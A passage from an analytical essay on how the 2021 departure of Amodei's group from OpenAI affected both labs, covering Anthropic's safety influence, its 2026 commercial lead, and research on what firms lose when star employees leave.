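Anthropic replies that a lab that cares about safety has to be at the frontier to influence the others. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially and by getting AI companies to compete on safety.

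The ChatGPT episode supports only part of this. It shows that Anthropic could influence OpenAI even as a small company with no public product. But OpenAI responded to the prospect of a rival launch, and Anthropic's caution had no visible effect on OpenAI. Anthropic had kept its restraint mostly private, so OpenAI faced little public pressure to match it.

Holding Claude back probably did some good. If Anthropic had released it in the summer of 2022, the boom might well have started several months earlier than it did. That is a good defence of the decision, but a weaker defence of founding the company, because without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to hold back. (Without the split, the same people might of course have built a chatbot at OpenAI, and Amodei might have argued against releasing it.)

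Later events support the reply better. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made developing stronger models conditional on better safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. They may have had other reasons, such as government pressure, but even some critics give Anthropic credit for this. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy.

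Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and with some sacrifices it made alone, including delaying its next big training run. But Anthropic has also become less strict under competition, dropping a commitment to pause by itself under certain conditions. It still seems to have influenced its rivals, and it could have made them more careful while also giving them a reason to hurry.

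### Anthropic's commercial lead in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, but that doesn't show that OpenAI slowed down after the split, because a rival can catch up by speeding up. If OpenAI reaches some level of capability in January, and a rival gets there that March rather than the following January, OpenAI's lead shrinks from twelve months to two even though OpenAI has moved no slower.

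| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in spring 2026 | $965 billion (May) | $852 billion (March) |
| Valuation in late 2026 | $1.5 trillion (price at listing, November) | $1.25 trillion (target for private funding) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Forecast share of US internet users who use its chatbot weekly, 2026 | 5.4% | 30% |

*Anthropic files to go public* (2026) describes the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI's spring figure comes from. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, which took its valuation past OpenAI's for the first time. The late-2026 valuations and the revenue figures come from a Fortune commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Anthropic's shares started at $83 at listing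 and passed $110 on 1 December, which implies a value of around $2 trillion. OpenAI has no public share price, so the comparison is rough.

The two companies earn money in different ways. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, the source of the forecast in the table, puts business customers at 80% of Anthropic's business. Pejic reports that Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, and argues that OpenAI made a mistake by putting consumers first. The Miami Herald dates Anthropic's surge to late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 became popular with programmers. OpenAI was meanwhile dividing its attention among a video generator, a shopping agent and a web browser. These choices concerned products and customers and came roughly five years after the split.

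OpenAI's sales were growing by roughly 50% a quarter in late 2026, about as fast as Anthropic's. OpenAI's losses were far larger, but a lab can lose money because it spends heavily on research.

Revenue doesn't always follow model quality. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still about $7 billion higher than OpenAI's.

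The split probably helped make OpenAI lose its commercial lead, since it created the company that took it. The rivalry also still seems to affect when OpenAI acts. In May 2026 many advisers expected OpenAI to move first toward a stock market listing. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Such a filing takes much longer than a week to prepare, so here too Anthropic can at most have changed the timing of a step OpenAI was already preparing.

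## What does the split show about losing key researchers?

The split shows that a frontier lab can lose many of its leading researchers and still train the best published model in the world within two years. Nobody can say how much better OpenAI would have done if they had stayed, and few other labs would have had Microsoft's computers to rely on. Some evidence from another industry also suggests that firms are in most danger when a group leaves together to start a rival nearby, as Amodei's group did.

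### Who cites the split

Few people have used the split as evidence about departures, and they draw quite different lessons from it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and most of the staff threatened to quit before he returned five days later. Fortune (2023) wrote that in a "worst-case scenario" some of OpenAI's best people could follow the Amodeis' example. It also quoted Schloetzer, a corporate governance specialist, who said that breaking up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation if having everyone in one place was so valuable. The 2021 split is a test of whether it was that valuable, but the article doesn't use it as one.

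In *Is OpenAI OK?*, written after Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls wondering in 2021 whether "the elves have left Middle Earth". On this view, OpenAI beat richer labs in 2020 because a few people, including Amodei, Kaplan, Radford and Sutskever, had the taste to bet on scaling early. Once scaling had been shown to work, any company with enough money could continue it. A lab that had lost that taste could therefore keep growing for years before it missed the next big idea. Gwern also describes the opposite possibility, that the departures matter little and OpenAI keeps outpacing everyone.

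This theory is hard to test, because a lab in decline would look healthy for years. Gwern's own dates also make the split a weak example. Gwern suspects that OpenAI began to decline after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and by then Amodei's group had been gone for 20 months.

Investors cite the split to show how well departing researchers can do, which is a separate matter from how much their old lab suffers. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 new research-led AI companies that have raised over $40 billion, many of them founded by people from the big labs. It calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back such companies, and the best outcome it describes is to "follow the Anthropic playbook". Radical Ventures funds several of these companies, so it has a reason to favor the comparison.

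### Two opposite conclusions

The argument that departures matter little relies on GPT-4:

1. In the winter of 2020–21 OpenAI lost many of its best researchers.
2. It then released ChatGPT and, with GPT-4, took a clear lead over its rivals.
3. A lab that had lost something important could not have done that.
4. So losing top researchers does a lab little harm.

The third premise is the weak one, because nobody can know how OpenAI would have done if Amodei's group had stayed. OpenAI might have finished GPT-4 six months sooner, or found the error in the scaling laws before DeepMind did. It might also have been slower, if the Amodeis and Brockman had kept quarrelling. OpenAI's lead in 2023 also depended partly on what Google did.

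The researchers who left had already published the scaling laws and much of GPT-3's design. OpenAI kept the code and most of GPT-3's other authors, and Microsoft supplied the compute. The argument therefore applies at best to labs that lose people after the main ideas are written down and that can still pay for the next model. If the same people had left in 2018, OpenAI might have done much worse.

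The opposite argument relies on Anthropic:

1. The people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic.
2. By 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation.
3. What people achieve at a new company shows what their old one lost.
4. So OpenAI lost a great deal.

The third premise fails here too. If Anthropic had run out of money in 2022, OpenAI would still have lost the same people. Anthropic's later success also depended heavily on its investors, later hires and decision to sell mainly to businesses, which OpenAI would not have gained by keeping the founders.

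The old company can also replace people, at least partly. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses an example to explain pay that also applies here. In a lab that can run ten large experiments at once, a superstar would get insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. If the superstar leaves and the other researcher takes over, the lab loses one insight, while a new lab that had nobody else to run its experiments gains three by hiring the superstar.

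Anthropic is also the example people remember because it succeeded. Radical Ventures itself expects that most of the new labs will never reach the frontier.

### What researchers' pay shows

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg took personal charge of recruiting for a "superintelligence" lab at Meta. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* mentions a rumoured offer of more than $200 million to the head of Apple's AI models. OpenAI was losing staff to Meta and gave all its employees a week off, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits the panic button* called a strategic retreat. If one researcher is worth $200 million, losing about thirteen people at once, as OpenAI did in the split, would seem disastrous.

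Epoch AI explains why this doesn't follow. It estimates that pay in AI research ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a superstar, and argues that much smaller differences in ability could produce such a gap. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that a larger number of slightly worse people be a poor substitute. In sprinting, which meets both conditions, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, yet most people don't know who came second.

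AI research meets these conditions too. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serves them all, so one good idea can improve the product for everybody. Labs also have too little compute to try everything, and two fairly good guesses about what to try are worth less than one excellent guess.

A lab could sensibly pay a fortune for a researcher whose departure might slow its research very little. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a researcher who raised its revenue by a quarter of one percent more than the next-best candidate would bring in an extra $100 million a year.

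A researcher's pay also reflects things the old lab doesn't lose when they leave. Rivals will pay for what top researchers know about the results of expensive experiments, but the old lab still has those results. Many top researchers also manage teams. And labs may misjudge how much individual researchers matter.

Individual salaries could understate the damage to OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that an extra superstar may add little to a lab that already has many. By the same reasoning, each further departure should hurt the lab more than the last. OpenAI lost both of the people who had predicted GPT-3's gains from scale, which could have hurt more than twice as much as losing one of them.

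Large offers have not kept people from leaving, either. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved about six months later to Thinking Machines, Murati's start-up (Fortune, 2025). Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures from Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise". Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that another of its co-founders, Lilian Weng, later rejoined OpenAI too. It also reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. A lab that loses someone today has a fair chance of hiring them back or hiring someone equally good from a rival. OpenAI had much less chance of that in 2021, when the people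 it had lost were running their own company.

### Compute or talent?

How much a departure hurts also depends on what limits a lab's progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference by being cleverer. Many of the most important ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. Good ideas also spread. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

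If that is right, OpenAI's recovery after the split is not surprising, since it kept its access to Microsoft's computers. But the labs with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so their success can't show whether compute or researchers matter more. Gwern gives two counterexamples. OpenAI had far fewer resources in 2020 than DeepMind or Google Brain and still beat them to GPT-3. The Chinese company Baidu published an early paper on scaling laws but did not go on to lead the field.

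I don't think the two can be separated very cleanly, because each helps a lab get the other.

 

Good judgement is so valuable because compute is limited, and a lab that can run only ten experiments needs to pick the right ten. Famous researchers also attract money for compute. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within four months of its announcement in June 2024, without a product. Compute also attracts researchers, and Axios lists it among the things they care about most. Anthropic started with no computers, and its founders' reputations helped it buy them.

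### Departures in other fields

The best-designed evidence comes from *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), which studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active and 5,267 colleagues who had written papers with them. Sudden deaths are useful because they are unrelated to how well the colleagues' work was going, whereas people often quit a company because something there has gone wrong. *Superstar Extinction* matched nearly every colleague with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had lived, and compared how the output of the two groups changed. The matched group stands in for what would have happened to the colleagues without the death, but there is no similar comparison for how OpenAI would have progressed without the split.

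After a star died, their colleagues' yearly output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only after three to four years. It was steeper for colleagues who worked on similar topics, but not significantly steeper for those who had worked with the star most often or most recently. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt colleagues more than losing the star's help with the work.

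The delay matters most for OpenAI. If a lab uses up a departed colleague's ideas slowly, GPT-4 may have come too early to show the damage, since it finished training only 20 months after Amodei's group left. The comparison is loose, though, because many of the stars' colleagues ran their own labs, and colleagues had last published with the star an average of nine years before the death. The stars also produced no new ideas after they died, whereas Anthropic's founders kept publishing papers that OpenAI could read.

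Losing a star researcher can also make room for other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field. Inside Higher Ed puts the increase at 8.6%, based on 452 deaths. Something similar may have happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where Brockman got to work on the main models only after the Amodeis had left.

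Research on people who change jobs bears more on Anthropic's success. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, in *Can They Take It With Them?*, studied star security analysts, who advise investors on shares. Those who switched employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Those who brought teammates with them showed no significant decline. (A related study, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, covered 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks.)

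Anthropic's founders moved as a team, so this research gives some reason to expect them to do well, even if OpenAI could easily replace them. The research doesn't measure what the analysts' old banks lost.

Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2009), in *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?*, measured the loss to the old firm. They used Census Bureau records on law firms in ten American states to track how each firm's revenue per employee changed as people left. A departure to an established firm made no significant difference. A departure to a start-up cut revenue per employee by $269, about 0.4% of the average, or roughly $23,000 in total for a firm of 85 people. The loss rose steeply with the leaver's pay and was about $1 million for someone who earned between $300,000 and $5 million.

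However, lawyers can take their clients with them, and OpenAI had few customers to lose in 2020. A struggling law firm may also lose revenue and staff at the same time without one causing the other. And the study excludes firms that lost more than 20 people from one pay class to start-ups, or to established firms, in a single year. Amodei's group was within that limit, but the study provides little evidence about mass departures.

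A larger study suggests that the damage depends on who leaves. *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance* (Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl, 2022) followed 30,911 Danish firms from 2000 to 2013. Losing well-paid staff to a start-up in the same industry hurt a firm's chances of survival more when those staff had worked there for a long time. Sales did not show the same pattern, and the researchers think this may be because the worst-hit firms had already closed. Dario Amodei had been at OpenAI for most of its existence, so by this measure he was the kind of employee whose departure does more harm.

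The closest match to the split comes from a study of Dutch accounting firms between 1880 and 1986. *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, by Wezel, Cattani and Pennings, found that a firm was most likely to dissolve when several members left together and set up a new firm in the same area. Anthropic's founding fits that description well, but an accounting firm has little besides its people and their clients, while OpenAI also had its code, its models and Microsoft's backing.

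Campbell and colleagues retell a famous Silicon Valley case that is much like the split. Eight researchers at William Shockley's semiconductor company tried to have him replaced, failed, and left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild's own employees later left to start Intel and other companies. Shockley's company and Fairchild both closed or became unimportant, whereas OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT.

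### The OpenAI departures of 2024

OpenAI lost another set of leaders in 2024. Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention*, counted only two of its 11 co-founders, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, as still working there full-time that September. (Brockman was on a sabbatical and later came back.)

| Date | Releases | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
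| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Sutskever, Leike |
| August 2024 | | Schulman |
| September 2024 | Preview of o1 | Murati, McGrew, Zoph |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | |
| April 2025 | o3 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | |

OpenAI's release dates show no obvious slowdown. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, compared with 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although version numbers don't mark equal steps. OpenAI previewed o1 less than two weeks before Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving, so it was developed while they were still there. The 2025 models are better evidence of what OpenAI could do without them, although o3 and GPT-5 continued the reasoning work behind o1.

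But OpenAI's rivals caught up again. By June 2025, Anthropic's newest models were beating OpenAI's best on important programming tests, according to Fortune (2025). As in 2021 and 2022, OpenAI could have lost ground either because it slowed down or because others sped up.

The 2024 departures were also a smaller shock than the list of names suggests. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low* found that only 41 (about 6%) of the 702 employees who signed the November 2023 letter supporting Altman had left by September 2024. The count relies on public employment data, so it probably misses a few departures. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI grew from about 750 people to at least 3,500. The people who left also went to several companies, whereas most of Amodei's group stayed together.

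Safety research was again the exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety were left. Gwern thinks such losses will eventually hurt OpenAI's models as well, because safety researchers produced RLHF, which made chatbots far more useful. This argument is reasonable but relies heavily on one example.

Two cases from one company are weak evidence about how losing key researchers affects a lab. OpenAI had the same chief executive and main source of compute in both cases, and there is no similar lab that kept its staff to compare it with. The cases also aren't independent, since the split created Anthropic, which hired Leike and Schulman in 2024. People also study OpenAI because it succeeded, and a lab that fell apart after losing its best researchers would attract much less attention. If such losses affect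 AI labs as slowly as they affected the life scientists that Azoulay and colleagues studied, the effects of the 2024 departures will not be clear until 2027 or 2028.
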